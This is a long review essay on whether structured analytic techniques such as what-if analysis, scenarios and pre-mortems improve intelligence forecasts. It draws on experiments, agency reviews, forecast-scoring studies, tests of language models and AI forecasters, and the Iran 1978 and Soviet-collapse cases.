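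The training took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. Collins adds in *Better forecasting* that scenario training also covered exploring assumptions, identifying drivers and thinking through the best and worst cases, so it included something close to a key assumptions check. Probability training taught people to ask how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to avoid overconfidence.

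Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if the event happens and 0.9² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50 per cent on a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5.

People with scenario training forecast more accurately than people with none, and people with probability training did better still. Both differences were statistically significant. The researchers also published average scores for forecasts made at different times, for questions that stayed open for at least a month. Averaging those figures across the three ways of working gives:

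| When people made the forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Last week | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Nearly all the benefit of scenario training came in the first week. The benefit was real but modest, about the same as always giving the right answer a 56 per cent chance instead of 54. Halfway through the time a question was open, it had almost gone, while people with probability training kept their advantage to the end. In the last week, teams with scenario training scored slightly worse than untrained teams (0.24 against 0.22, where lower is better), although the difference may be noise.

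A plausible explanation for this pattern is that forecasters have little news when a question opens, and thinking through the possibilities may stop them from settling on the first one that comes to mind. Later, everyone can read the same reports, and imagining other outcomes adds less. If that is right, what-if analysis should be most useful early, before events have begun to favour one outcome.

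The training module may explain why scenarios reduced accuracy in Tetlock's exercises but improved it in the tournament. It included warnings against predicting too much change, against incoherent scenarios and against probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent. These are almost exactly the faults that Tetlock had found, and people who knew about them may have got some of the benefits of scenarios without the usual loss of accuracy.

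The tournament can't confirm this, because nobody received scenario training without the warnings. The forecasters also may not have built scenarios for most of their questions, since they did the training once and then had a long list of events to forecast while competing in a public ranking. The comparison group got no training, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra attention rather than the training's content. Adding the warnings to a what-if exercise would still be sensible, since they take a few minutes and address a known fault.

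In the second year, the researchers kept the most effective approaches from the first and dropped scenario training. An office with only an hour to improve its analysts' forecasts should likewise teach them about probability instead of scenarios. But a lesson on base rates would not produce a list of pathways or indicators, and the tournament did not measure how well people prepared for surprises.

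### Pre-mortems

A pre-mortem is closer to what-if analysis than most scenario exercises are, because participants assume a single outcome. Researchers have also tested it more often, mostly with people evaluating plans.

The original evidence is a 1989 experiment, cited by Klein, in which people who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. This is the most direct evidence for assuming an event instead of debating whether it will happen, but the finding concerns only the number of reasons, not their quality.

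Collins describes a 2010 study in which Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an outbreak of H1N1 flu, each using one of five methods. Students who did a pre-mortem, in which they imagined that the plan had failed, lost about twice as much confidence in it as students who listed pros and cons or only cons. The researchers attributed the larger drop to treating the failure as certain and concentrating on reasons for it. When the students went on to suggest solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

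Two later sets of experiments had similar results. Keysor and colleagues gave 53 students a university's plan for responding to a possible security breach, under which everyone had five days to change their email password. Students who did a pre-mortem lost more confidence in the plan than students who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, those who did the pre-mortem alone lost about as much confidence as those who did it in groups. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports a pilot and three larger studies with 2,345 participants in all. Participants predicted basketball and fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failure were again less confident, especially compared with those who imagined success.

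Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident to begin with. Nobody carried out the flu plan, so the students who lost confidence in it may have become more realistic or just more pessimistic. Together with Tetlock's results, these experiments suggest that a what-if exercise would make most offices less sure of their analytic line, but they cannot show whether the offices' judgments would become more accurate.

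Gandhi also found that people who imagined their own failure tended to blame causes outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, more than their own skill or effort. The pre-mortem made no difference to whether they tried to improve their results, such as by doing research or changing a prediction. Intelligence analysts might show the same pattern. Asked why their judgment on the kingdom proved wrong, they might write that the king died suddenly or that a source lied, and never mention that they had stopped checking who paid the guard. Sports bets and health goals are very different from intelligence work, but the leader of a pre-mortem could guard against this by asking the team to name at least one mistake of its own.

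In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop tested whether a pre-mortem produces better ideas than ordinary brainstorming. In teams of four to six, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers considered a plan to fit a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Each team had 45 minutes to identify risks and propose changes, using either a pre-mortem or brainstorming. A panel of senior faculty then scored each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method had produced it. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that scored well on both, and their changes to the plan were more effective.

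The torpedo plan came from a real project with serious problems that its planners had missed, and pre-mortem teams were better at naming those problems. This is the best experimental support for what-if analysis, because it shows that people who assume a failure can find more causes, including ones that really operated. However, there were only about 20 teams, and every team studied a project that had run into trouble. A method that led people to predict problems in any project would also have done well. To measure how many false alarms the pre-mortem produces, researchers would also need to test teams on projects that went smoothly.

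Only one of these experiments measured performance in the field. In 2017 a student at Michigan Technological University reported on 52 army cadets, whose teams completed six timed exercises. Teams that did a pre-mortem committed fewer fouls and fixated less on a single approach than teams that used the standard military method, and they took no longer. In two follow-up experiments, the student compared the pre-mortem with imagining the worst case. In one, 72 people worked alone, and the number of reasons they produced showed no clear difference between the methods. In the other, 82 people produced more reasons with the pre-mortem. The wording of the instruction may therefore matter less than getting people to think about failure at all. If so, what-if analysis and high-impact/low-probability analysis should work about equally well.

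Some of the benefit of a pre-mortem comes from fixing the weaknesses it reveals. Cadets in an exercise can do this by changing their plan, but analysts cannot prevent the fall of a foreign government. The nearest equivalent for analysts is to adjust their forecast or watch for new indicators, and none of these experiments tested whether people do that well.

### Language models

Researchers have also begun to give structured techniques to large language models. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, tested 15 models on 988 cases from six fields, including finance, safety investigation and biomedical science. They took finished reports and papers, removed the conclusions, and asked each model to propose hypotheses worth investigating. Each model did this once directly and once with access to 12 techniques from Heuer and Pherson's handbook, such as the key assumptions check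 and analysis of competing hypotheses. The model could choose which techniques to use and in what order.

Another language model compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers turned the results into ratings like those used in chess. The techniques raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 88 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by nearly 60. These changes are substantial, since the best and worst models were just over 360 points apart without the techniques. Stronger models did not benefit consistently more or less than weaker ones.

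Zhong and colleagues found that the techniques sometimes did harm by leading a model, over several steps, to a narrower set of hypotheses. An analyst could make the same mistake by discarding possibilities at each step, although the techniques are supposed to keep them open.

The judging model ranked the models almost exactly as human experts did, but both it and the experts assessed qualities such as how well a hypothesis fitted the facts and how distinct it was from the others, without checking whether it was true. Because each model chose its own combination of techniques, the results don't show what the key assumptions check contributed.

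*What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?* (2026) describes a smaller comparison that scored hypotheses against an answer key. The researchers gave language models ten documents about possible terrorist activity and asked them either to form hypotheses freely or to follow fixed steps. They used the work of untrained people hired online as a baseline. This is closer to a test of accuracy, but it involves a single small set of documents, and the researchers call it preliminary.

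Other developers are building tools that help people apply the techniques. *GroundWork* (2026) presents a program in which an analyst lays out competing judgments and the assumptions behind them, and a language model helps examine the evidence. In one example, the analyst asks whether the United States can close its gap in rare-earth magnet supply within five years. The developers evaluated the program through worked examples and experts' comments, which can show that people find it useful but not that it improves their judgments.

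Researchers could test what-if analysis directly and cheaply on language models. They could take several hundred questions whose answers became known only after a model's training ended, and block its access to later news. They could then have it forecast the answer to each question after a what-if exercise, after an equally long exercise defending the expected outcome, and with no exercise. Human analysts might respond differently, but the results would show which versions of the what-if exercise were worth the expense of testing on people.

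## What agencies' own reports, surveys and forecasts show

Unlike people in an experiment, analysts at work can usually choose whether to use a technique, so it can help an agency only if they do. Agencies' own papers and surveys of their analysts give some idea of how often analysts use these techniques. Researchers have also scored the forecasts of a few offices, which shows how much room any technique has to improve them.

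### Structured techniques in 63 papers

Artner and colleagues searched 63 American intelligence papers for signs of structured techniques. Some came from the CIA and some from the National Intelligence Council, which writes on behalf of all the agencies. The rest were a mix of CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers on four issues.

| Papers | Number | Openly used a technique | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
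| CIA assessments, two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 | Scenarios (3), key assumptions check, indicators, debate between two teams |
| National Intelligence Council products, July 2014 | 14 | 4 | Scenarios (2), what-if analysis, indicators |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers, 2013 | 20 | 8 | Scenarios (5), brainstorming, indicators, historical analogies |

Only 18 of the 63 papers, or 29 per cent, openly used a technique, and ten of those used scenarios. There was one what-if analysis and one key assumptions check.

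Analysts may have used other techniques without mentioning them, since a brainstorming session or an assumptions check may not show in the finished text. Artner and colleagues thought this unlikely for most of the CIA papers, because nearly all included a note on how the analysts had done the research. If anything, the sample probably overstates how common the techniques were across the agencies' whole output, because the researchers concentrated on longer papers, where they expected to find more techniques, and most of what analysts write is short.

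For the Council's what-if paper, analysts from several agencies assumed that a damaging event had happened, then asked what could set it off, what would affect its timing, and who might carry it out, against which targets and by what methods. Their approach followed the CIA's procedure more closely than the 1990 box on Yugoslavia did. Artner and colleagues thought the paper gave a strong warning, but it included no probability for the event, so nobody can later check whether the warning was too strong or too weak.

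The key assumptions check was close to a textbook example. CIA analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment. For each one, they set out the evidence for and against it, the gaps in the information and the consequences if it was wrong. They also asked whether it had once been true but no longer was. In an appendix, they rated their confidence in each assumption and how much the conclusion depended on it, and noted dissenting views. Artner and colleagues thought the paper would be most useful to officials who already knew the subject well. A senior reader who wanted a single most likely outcome would probably have found it frustrating.

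The CIA wrote its indicator paper at the request of senior policymakers who wanted to track the spread of a certain kind of instability. It based the indicators on statistical models and academic case studies, so the list had a better basis than most. But indicators taken from past cases may fail to signal a new kind of upheaval. In several of the scenario papers, the indicators were so general that Artner and colleagues doubted anyone could detect or measure them.

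One of the Council's memos depended on a crucial assumption that the reviewers considered open to challenge. They thought its writers should have weighed the evidence for the assumption and added a brief what-if analysis of what would follow if it was wrong.

### Why a broader range is not greater accuracy

Artner and colleagues concluded that papers using structured techniques covered a broader range of outcomes. The other papers mostly projected existing trends forward without examining the assumptions behind those projections.

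This finding is partly true by definition, because a scenario paper has to describe several scenarios. The analysts also chose when to use a technique, and may have used one mainly on subjects where several outcomes already seemed possible. Artner and colleagues did not examine whether the papers' judgments were accurate, and they offered the review as a trial run for a larger one.

Considering more outcomes can even make forecasts worse. Suppose existing trends continue in nine countries out of ten. An analyst who gives continuity a 90 per cent chance in every country has an average Brier score of 0.18. If a scenario exercise persuades the analyst to say 60 per cent instead, the average doubles to 0.36, and higher scores are worse. A minister dealing with the tenth country might still prefer the papers from the scenario exercise if one of the scenarios resembled what happened there. Researchers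 could check this only by returning to the papers some years later, which the 2014 reviewers could not do.

### Who uses the techniques

In September 2001, before the reforms that followed the Iraq failure, the anthropologist Rob Johnston began a study of American intelligence analysts that included 489 interviews. His book, *Analytic Culture in the US Intelligence Community* (Center for the Study of Intelligence, 2005), reports that the agencies had no standard analytic method. Most often, analysts held a limited brainstorming session based on what their office had already written, which made them likely to confirm its earlier view.

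Agencies have since trained many analysts in structured techniques, but some trained analysts may never use them. For his dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Stephen Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one US agency and held follow-up interviews with 15. One in three said they never used the techniques. Use was more strongly associated with training (0.41) than with thinking the techniques valuable (0.23), on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

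Coulthart found no statistically significant relationship between time pressure and use of the techniques. This is surprising, because nearly everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed said that many analysts found the techniques too time-consuming. Perhaps almost all analysts are short of time, whether or not they use the techniques. Some may also say they have no time because it is more polite than saying a technique isn't worth the effort. With 80 respondents from one agency, Coulthart could also have missed a modest effect.

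His results suggest that an agency wanting wider use of the techniques should start with training, although part of the association between training and use may arise because people who already like the techniques sign up for more courses. Wider use would be worthwhile only if the techniques improve the quality of the work.

### Whether graders agree

Agencies usually measure quality by having graders score papers against the standards in Directive 203. Artner and colleagues suggested comparing the scores of papers that use structured techniques with those of papers that don't. Such a comparison would mean little if two graders gave the same paper very different scores.

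Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, tested how closely postgraduate students agreed when they marked reports using a simplified version of ODNI's rating scale. In the first experiment, 41 students marked 27 reports on reasoning problems, with three students marking each report. Agreement was only 0.29, where 1 would be perfect. It fell to about zero when the researchers gave more weight to evidence and reasoning than to presentation.

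In the second experiment, 36 other students first practised on a sample report in small groups and had to agree on its marks. They then marked new reports alone, and agreement rose to 0.61. This calculation used only ten reports, so the result is compatible with anything from no agreement to 0.89.

The design may also have exaggerated the benefit of the practice session. The researchers had chosen the reports on which the first students disagreed most, and agreement on these would probably have improved somewhat by chance. Students who had practised together also marked the same report, so members of a group that had learned to mark generously would agree with one another even if another group might have given the report much lower marks.

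A journal editorial, *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, summarises a related study in which Marcoci and others found that single graders were unreliable and that a reliable score required at least three. In ODNI's procedure, two people agree on a score and a third checks it. ODNI's scores may therefore be reliable enough to compare large groups of papers, although graders who confer are less useful than those who work independently.

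Even graders who agreed perfectly would tend to favour papers that use structured techniques, because the standards reward much of what the techniques produce. In the review of 63 papers, those that used techniques scored clearly higher on the standard for considering alternatives. An analyst could gain marks on that standard by adding three far-fetched scenarios, without improving the main judgment.

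Manger and van der Weide (2025), in *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, examined whether papers that follow the standards make better predictions. They used 105 assessments that trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces had written between 2018 and 2023. Assessments with successful predictions scored higher on the American rating scale than those whose predictions failed, and higher than those that put the chances at 50-50, which tell a reader very little. But high scores were only weakly related to how precise the trainees' probabilities were.

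This gives the standards some support, though capable trainees may both write more rigorous papers and predict better, even if the rigour doesn't improve their predictions. The study also measured how well trainees followed general standards, which doesn't require any structured technique.

### Fifteen Canadian analysts and 1,514 forecasts

Researchers can avoid the problems of grading by comparing forecasts with events. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, did this for a division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat that covered the Middle East and Africa. Between 2005 and 2011, its 15 analysts gave numerical probabilities for their forecasts in internal versions of their reports. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch a war in the next six months. Readers outside the office never saw these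 probabilities. Two experts from outside the division later worked out what had happened.

The analysts gave a probability on the correct side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of the 1,514 forecasts. Their forecasts accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 per cent for the best political experts in Tetlock's research. The two groups answered different questions, so the gap may partly reflect differences in difficulty.

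Their main fault was underconfidence. Events they rated as likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they rated as unlikely happened less often. The typical gap between their probabilities and the actual frequencies was 12.7 percentage points. They were most underconfident on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts become cautious because they have to defend their judgments to sceptical managers and readers.

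A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2018), scored 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words such as "likely". These were again accurate but underconfident, and the researchers found no support for the idea that the analysts did well mainly because the topics were easy. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (2018), Mandel and Tetlock cite such results to support the critics' objection that biases come in opposed pairs.

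Nobody compared Canadian analysts who used structured techniques with others who did not, so we can't tell from the record whether the techniques helped. The record is still useful for deciding when to use them. In experiments, pre-mortems made people less confident. If they had the same effect on this division's analysts, they would have worsened the analysts' usual error, which was underconfidence.

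What-if analysis, however, is meant for unusual cases. About 90 of the 1,514 forecasts were on the wrong side of 50 per cent, and an average gives each of them the same weight as a correct forecast about a routine meeting. An office can therefore have a good average and still miss a coup. The published scores don't show how serious these errors were, or whether the analysts could have found them by questioning their assumptions.

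### Intelligence reports against a prediction market

The evidence on American forecasts is less favourable, but researchers dispute what it means. It comes from a prediction market that US agencies ran on their internal network. Participants used points to trade shares in events such as an election result, and the price of a share served as the group's estimate of the event's probability.

In 2018, two researchers compared the market with 41 intelligence reports to which several agencies had contributed. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so the researchers drew up 99 questions from them and asked five experienced analysts what probability each report implied, though not every analyst read every report. The market's probabilities were off by 30 percentage points on average, and those the analysts inferred from the reports were off by 42.

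Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate...*, objected that the study had mostly measured the five readers rather than the reports. Each reader had given a personal forecast before opening a report, and these forecasts were about as accurate as the market's. The readers' estimates of what a report implied were also strongly related to their own opinions. The reports may have scored badly because the readers had trouble working out what the writers meant.

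Readers had considerable trouble interpreting the reports. At least two people read the relevant report for 83 of the questions, and on 22 of these their estimates differed by 50 points or more. Mandel's objection is therefore a better defence of the analysts than of their reports. A minister has to guess at the meaning of the same words, and an analyst's good private estimate is of little use if readers can't work it out from the report.

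The study also offers slight evidence that a report can help readers even when its forecast doesn't. In 37 cases, a reader's own forecast moved away from what the report seemed to imply, and in 32 of those it became more accurate. The two researchers suggest that the readers had learned from the report's explanation of causes while rejecting its conclusion. Defenders of structured techniques make a similar claim for scenarios. But the 37 cases are a small part of the data, and the readers were also considering more recent events when they changed their forecasts.

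Mandel proposed a fairer trial, in which analysts working in the usual way would answer the same questions as the market. Some could express likelihood using the terms in Directive 203 and others could use numbers. An agency running such a trial could also test what-if analysis with little extra effort by having one more group do a what-if exercise before forecasting.

### Correcting and pooling probabilities

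Instead of relying on techniques that change how analysts think, critics such as Mandel want agencies to look at ways of improving probabilities after analysts have given them. One way is recalibration, which adjusts an office's numbers to offset a bias in its past forecasts. For the underconfident Canadian division, Mandel and Barnes moved every probability away from 50 per cent with this formula, in which *f* is the original forecast and *t* the corrected one:

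t = fᵃ ÷ [fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ]

The formula raises the odds to the power *a*, and a value of 2.2 worked best for the Canadian forecasts. For example, a forecast of 75 per cent means odds of 3 to 1. Raising 3 to the power 2.2 gives new odds of about 11 to 1, or about 92 per cent. A forecast of 50 per cent does not change.

Recalibration reduced the typical gap between the probabilities and the actual frequencies from 12.7 points to 4.2. Mandel and Barnes chose the value of *a* using the same forecasts they used to measure the improvement, so an office should expect a smaller gain on new forecasts. They also warn other agencies not to copy the formula without first studying their own records. In the American comparison, for example, only eight of the 24 events that the reports seemed to rate between 60 and 80 per cent happened. The Canadian formula would have raised a forecast of 70 per cent to 87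 and made the error larger.

Recalibration is also risky for the unlikely events that what-if analysis deals with. The formula turns a 10 per cent chance into less than 1 per cent. In a simpler version, which uses only the points on the division's own scale, 10 per cent becomes zero. This may be right on average if the events a division calls unlikely rarely happen, but a minister who reads that the king has no chance of falling will not plan for his fall. An office could recalibrate its routine forecasts but not its warnings of rare disasters.

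Researchers used the answers of the 50 British analysts in the tribe experiment to measure how much pooling, or averaging several people's probabilities, improves accuracy. The analysts' probabilities for the four tribes added up to far more than 100 per cent, so the researchers first adjusted each analyst's answers as little as possible to make them total 100. If someone had given 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent, for instance, they would have taken five points off each. This correction alone cut the average error from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging all 50 analysts' corrected answers cut it to 9, a total reduction of 61 per cent.

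Part of this gain required no knowledge of the tribes. A person who gave each tribe 25 per cent would have missed by about 13.5 points, which is better than the typical analyst did even after the correction. Averaging tends to pull answers towards an even split, and the researchers found that it reduced the error of random numbers by a similar amount. But the analysts did have some knowledge to pool, because averaging more analysts' answers also brought the ranking of the tribes closer to the correct order, which did not happen with random numbers.

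Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three people, so an office would need only that many analysts to estimate each step of a what-if pathway. Correcting and averaging made the British analysts' judgments much more accurate, whereas experiments on structured techniques have had mixed results. But averaging can't identify a pathway that every analyst has overlooked.

### AI forecasters and the limits of scoring

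AI systems can now supply such probabilities about as well as skilled people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

The professionals still had an advantage as individuals, since four of them ranked above every bot. The contest also shows that pooling works only if the forecasters are good enough. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points because the weaker bots lowered the average.

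The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar result with a different set of questions. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), it found no statistically significant difference in performance between several AI systems and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the institute estimated how the superforecasters would have done on later questions. It planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn of 2026.

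An intelligence office could use such systems to follow many more indicators than its analysts have time for. For the imaginary kingdom, a system could forecast every morning whether the national guard's wages will be late this month, whether the price of fuel will rise by a tenth, and whether the king will appear at the next state ceremony. The analysts would still have to decide which of these events matter and what they would mean together.

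All these methods need questions with clear answers that arrive fairly soon. Otherwise nobody can tell how accurate a forecaster is, and an office has no record from which to correct its estimates. Many of the judgments in intelligence reports don't meet this condition. Mandel and Barnes could score only 39 per cent of the 3,881 judgments they started with. A quarter of the judgments explained events instead of predicting them, and some of the forecasts were too vague to score.

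Another 15 per cent were conditional, such as a forecast that one event is likely if another happens first. What-if pathways consist largely of such statements. A forecast like "If the king dies, the princes will fight over the throne" can be scored only after the king dies, so an office may wait decades to learn whether its analysts make such forecasts well.

When analysts replace a vague question with a precise one, the new question may leave out much of what they wanted to know. The researchers who studied the prediction market illustrated this with an invented report that a country was at greater risk of widespread internal violence. To make this precise, they asked whether fighting between two groups would kill at least 100 people within a week, including at least ten on each side. If the fighting killed 60 people every week for a year, more than 3,000 would die, but the correct answer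 would still be no.

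## How analysts have handled slow change in the past

Iran's revolution built up over more than a year, through protests that often closely resembled earlier ones. Students demonstrated in the autumn of 1977, and riots broke out in several cities in 1978. By early November, strikes had cut oil production to about a quarter of normal and the Shah had appointed a military government. He left the country in January 1979. American analysts followed these events closely, but until mid-October 1978 nearly all of them expected him to stay in power.

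In *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis Mid-1977*, Devlin and Jervis (1979) reviewed for the CIA what its analysts had known and written up to 7 November 1978. According to the National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, the main author was Robert Jervis, a political scientist who was then a consultant to the agency. John Devlin accepted some responsibility for the faults of one of the papers he and Jervis criticised.

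### Two beliefs that events could not refute

Analysts expected the regime to survive largely because they believed that the Shah would use force if the protests became really serious, as he had in 1963, and that the opposition would split, with moderate clerics accepting a compromise that the exiled Ayatollah Khomeini rejected. Neither belief was foolish, and many journalists and even some of the Shah's enemies thought he could crush any serious challenge.

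Hardly any event could prove these beliefs wrong in time. The Shah could hold back for now and still crack down later, and a united opposition could still split. Analysts even found his restraint reassuring. They assumed he would use force in a serious crisis, so they concluded from his restraint that the crisis was not serious. Only unrest large enough to threaten the regime could refute this reasoning, and by then a warning would be of little use.

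A key assumptions check would probably have listed both beliefs, but analysts could have marked them as well supported and moved on. They also needed to ask what evidence they would see if a belief were false, and how soon. If the Shah was not going to use force, they would have seen very little sign of it until the situation was desperate. Devlin and Jervis thought this should have limited analysts' confidence, and that the CIA should have told its readers about the problem.

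The check might also have shown that the beliefs conflicted. Repression would tend to unite the opposition, but the longer the Shah waited for it to split, the more force he would need.

Some evidence suggested that the Shah would not crack down. In November 1977 he sent thugs to break up a large, peaceful meeting of dissidents, but he soon restrained his secret police again. In September 1978 his generals had to persuade him to impose martial law. The United States was urging him to use as little force as possible, and people who met him that year often found him depressed and uncertain. Devlin and Jervis admit that these signs stand out mainly in hindsight.

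The CIA produced no paper on whether the Shah's regime could be overthrown, or on whether he would use force. According to a CIA memo written after the revolution, the only what-if question analysts had considered was what would happen if the Shah died. Until November 1978 they expected his family, the elite and the army to hold the monarchy together. In August 1978 the agency issued a paper on an orderly succession, and wrote in the preface that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a "prerevolutionary" situation. Analysts had finished the paper in early summer, and apparently nobody asked whether it was still suitable to publish. As with the 1990 estimate on Yugoslavia, the choice of event mattered at least as much as the method.

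### What explicit predictions might have changed

Devlin and Jervis recommended that analysts make specific predictions, if only for their own use, about what should not happen if their view was right. In December 1977 the American embassy in Tehran wrote that the authorities would restore order by force if student protests continued. Officials made similar statements throughout 1978 as the unrest grew far worse, and nobody pointed out that officials had said the same about much milder protests. If officials had written down how much disorder they expected the Shah to tolerate, they would have seen him tolerate more.

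They could have tested the belief in a split in the same way. In mid-August 1978 the embassy suggested that replacing the prime minister and some of his cabinet and starting a serious campaign against corruption might satisfy the moderates. Within weeks a new government had gone much further, but the moderates were still not satisfied.

Such predictions are an unusual kind of indicator. In a what-if exercise, analysts list signs that a feared event is approaching, so they have to imagine the event first. Devlin and Jervis wanted signs that the expected future was not arriving, which analysts can list without knowing what will replace it. This was an advantage in Iran. Devlin and Jervis could think of no other recent case in which a mass uprising had overthrown an established regime with large, united security forces. A list of indicators drawn from past coups would have pointed analysts to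 the army, which stayed loyal until very late.

A failed prediction would have given analysts reason to re-examine their beliefs, but it would not have shown that the Shah was about to fall. Devlin and Jervis thought better methods would have improved the odds of recognising before November that he was in deep trouble. Even so, analysts were unlikely to see extreme danger much before September, given what most of them believed at the start and how little information they had. Better methods would therefore probably have gained them only weeks of warning, perhaps two months.

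No technique could have supplied the missing information. American officials in Iran dealt mainly with the elite, and the CIA did not know what Khomeini was saying on the recordings that circulated there. Devlin and Jervis found the word "hate" only once in the official documents, in a report on one ayatollah's feelings about another. The information was missing partly because officials thought Iran was stable, so they gave its domestic politics a low priority and collected little that could have made them doubt that view.

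Connelly, Hicks and colleagues later used computers to analyse diplomatic cables in bulk (*New Evidence and New Methods for Analyzing the Iranian Revolution*, 2021). They found that officials in Iran had reported the protests but had not stressed how serious the situation was until it was too late.

### Why specialists miss small increments

Devlin and Jervis imagined an analyst who fell into a coma in the autumn of 1977 and woke the following summer. The strength of the opposition would have amazed this analyst, and the contrast would probably have been enough to cast doubt on the old assumptions. The real analysts got the same news in small pieces, few of them startling. They compared each demonstration with those of recent weeks, so the amount of unrest they considered normal grew with the protests. Frequent lulls also made every peak look temporary.

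Bayes' rule shows how much an analyst can lose this way. Suppose the chance that a ruler will fall is 5 per cent, and a report arrives that is 1.3 times as likely if he is about to fall as if he is not. The probability rises to only 6.4 per cent, and an analyst could reasonably decide that nothing has changed. But ten independent reports of this strength multiply the odds by almost 14 and raise the probability to about 42 per cent. An analyst who rounds back to 5 per cent after each report will miss the whole increase. Real reports are seldom fully independent, so the true increase would usually be smaller, but it is still a mistake to round it away.

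Specialists may be especially prone to this because they have the most to unlearn. Davis calls this the paradox of expertise in an essay reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016). One of his examples is the CIA's senior political analyst on Iran, who had covered the country for more than twenty years and spoke Farsi. Davis also quotes an analyst of Eastern Europe who misjudged the events of 1989 and saw a nearly perfect correlation between the depth of colleagues' expertise and the time they took to recognise what was happening in the streets. On 9 November, the day the Berlin Wall opened, CIA experts were explaining to President George H. W. Bush why it was unlikely to come down soon when an aide suggested turning on the television.

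These are anecdotes, and Davis does not suggest replacing specialists with people who know less. Specialists' expectations are usually right, because most situations continue much as before. But an agency could occasionally ask someone from another desk to read the file. In the Iranian case, one of the people who had become relatively pessimistic by early October was new to the job.

The Defense Intelligence Agency's 2008 primer recommends indicators for this problem, but they can fail if analysts keep moving the threshold for alarm. In Davis's account of the 1973 Middle East war, a CIA supervisor recalled that his analysts had decided not to panic until they saw a certain sign. When it appeared, they waited for a second, and then for a third. By the time they saw the third, the war had begun.

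The primer also teaches analysts to draw up chronologies, which may suit slow change better. Devlin and Jervis thought that rereading six months of reports together might have influenced the Iran analysts more than reading each one as it arrived. A chronology makes such rereading easy and doesn't require analysts to guess in advance which signs will matter.

### Soviet decline and Soviet collapse

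Analysts recognised the slow change in the Soviet Union early, but this did not enable them to predict how it would end. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Douglas MacEachin, the CIA manager who introduced linchpin analysis, answered the agency's critics in *The Record Versus the Charges* (1996). He assembled 36 documents, many of them public from the start, which show that the CIA had reported a deteriorating economy and growing social problems since the mid-1970s.

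Bruce Berkowitz makes a similar case in the CIA's *Ronald Reagan, Intelligence and the End of the Cold War*. He distinguishes three kinds of warning by how far ahead they look:

| Kind of warning | What American analysts wrote |
|---|---|
| Long decline, five to ten years ahead | 1977: the formula behind Soviet growth will no longer work, and leaders face hard choices |
| Possible crisis, one to five years ahead | 1985: society's troubles will not threaten Kremlin control; 1989: the system's stability could be at risk, and a coup is possible |
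| Imminent collapse, a year or less ahead | April 1991: explosive events, including a coup by reactionaries, are increasingly possible |

The CIA's record on the long Soviet decline is good. MacEachin was defending work he had helped to manage, since he headed the CIA's Soviet office for a time, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 1991 hearings. But outside economists reviewed the record for the House intelligence committee in 1991 and found it hard to believe that anyone who had read the CIA's annual public reports could think the Soviet economy was booming.

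Critics had better grounds for attacking the CIA's numbers. The agency calculated that Soviet output grew by nearly 2 per cent a year in the early 1980s, and wrote in 1989 that Soviet output had once reached nearly 60 per cent of American output. The 60 per cent figure was an average of two estimates, one in roubles and one in dollars, that were more than 25 percentage points apart. The economist Anders Åslund argued that a country growing at the CIA's rate would have had little need for reform. MacEachin replied that total output includes weapons, waste and goods that nobody buys, so it can grow while the economy fails its people. If he was right, output would have been a poor indicator of the trouble that mattered most, however accurately the CIA measured it.

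The agency was much worse at foreseeing the collapse. MacEachin concedes that it did not call a break-up inevitable, and argues that nobody could have, because the outcome depended on individuals. The party might have chosen a different leader in 1985, and Mikhail Gorbachev himself could not have predicted all the decisions he would make. MacEachin says economic and social conditions made it inevitable only that "something would happen", and that the CIA reported this clearly. His argument about individuals is persuasive, but a forecast that something will happen is almost as hard to refute as the belief that the Shah would eventually use force.

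Berkowitz's defence of the 1985 estimate is also too generous. He notes that such estimates normally looked five years ahead and that the collapse came just after that. But the drafters wrote that the country's troubles would not challenge Kremlin control over the next five years "and for the foreseeable future", so their forecast extended beyond the usual five years.

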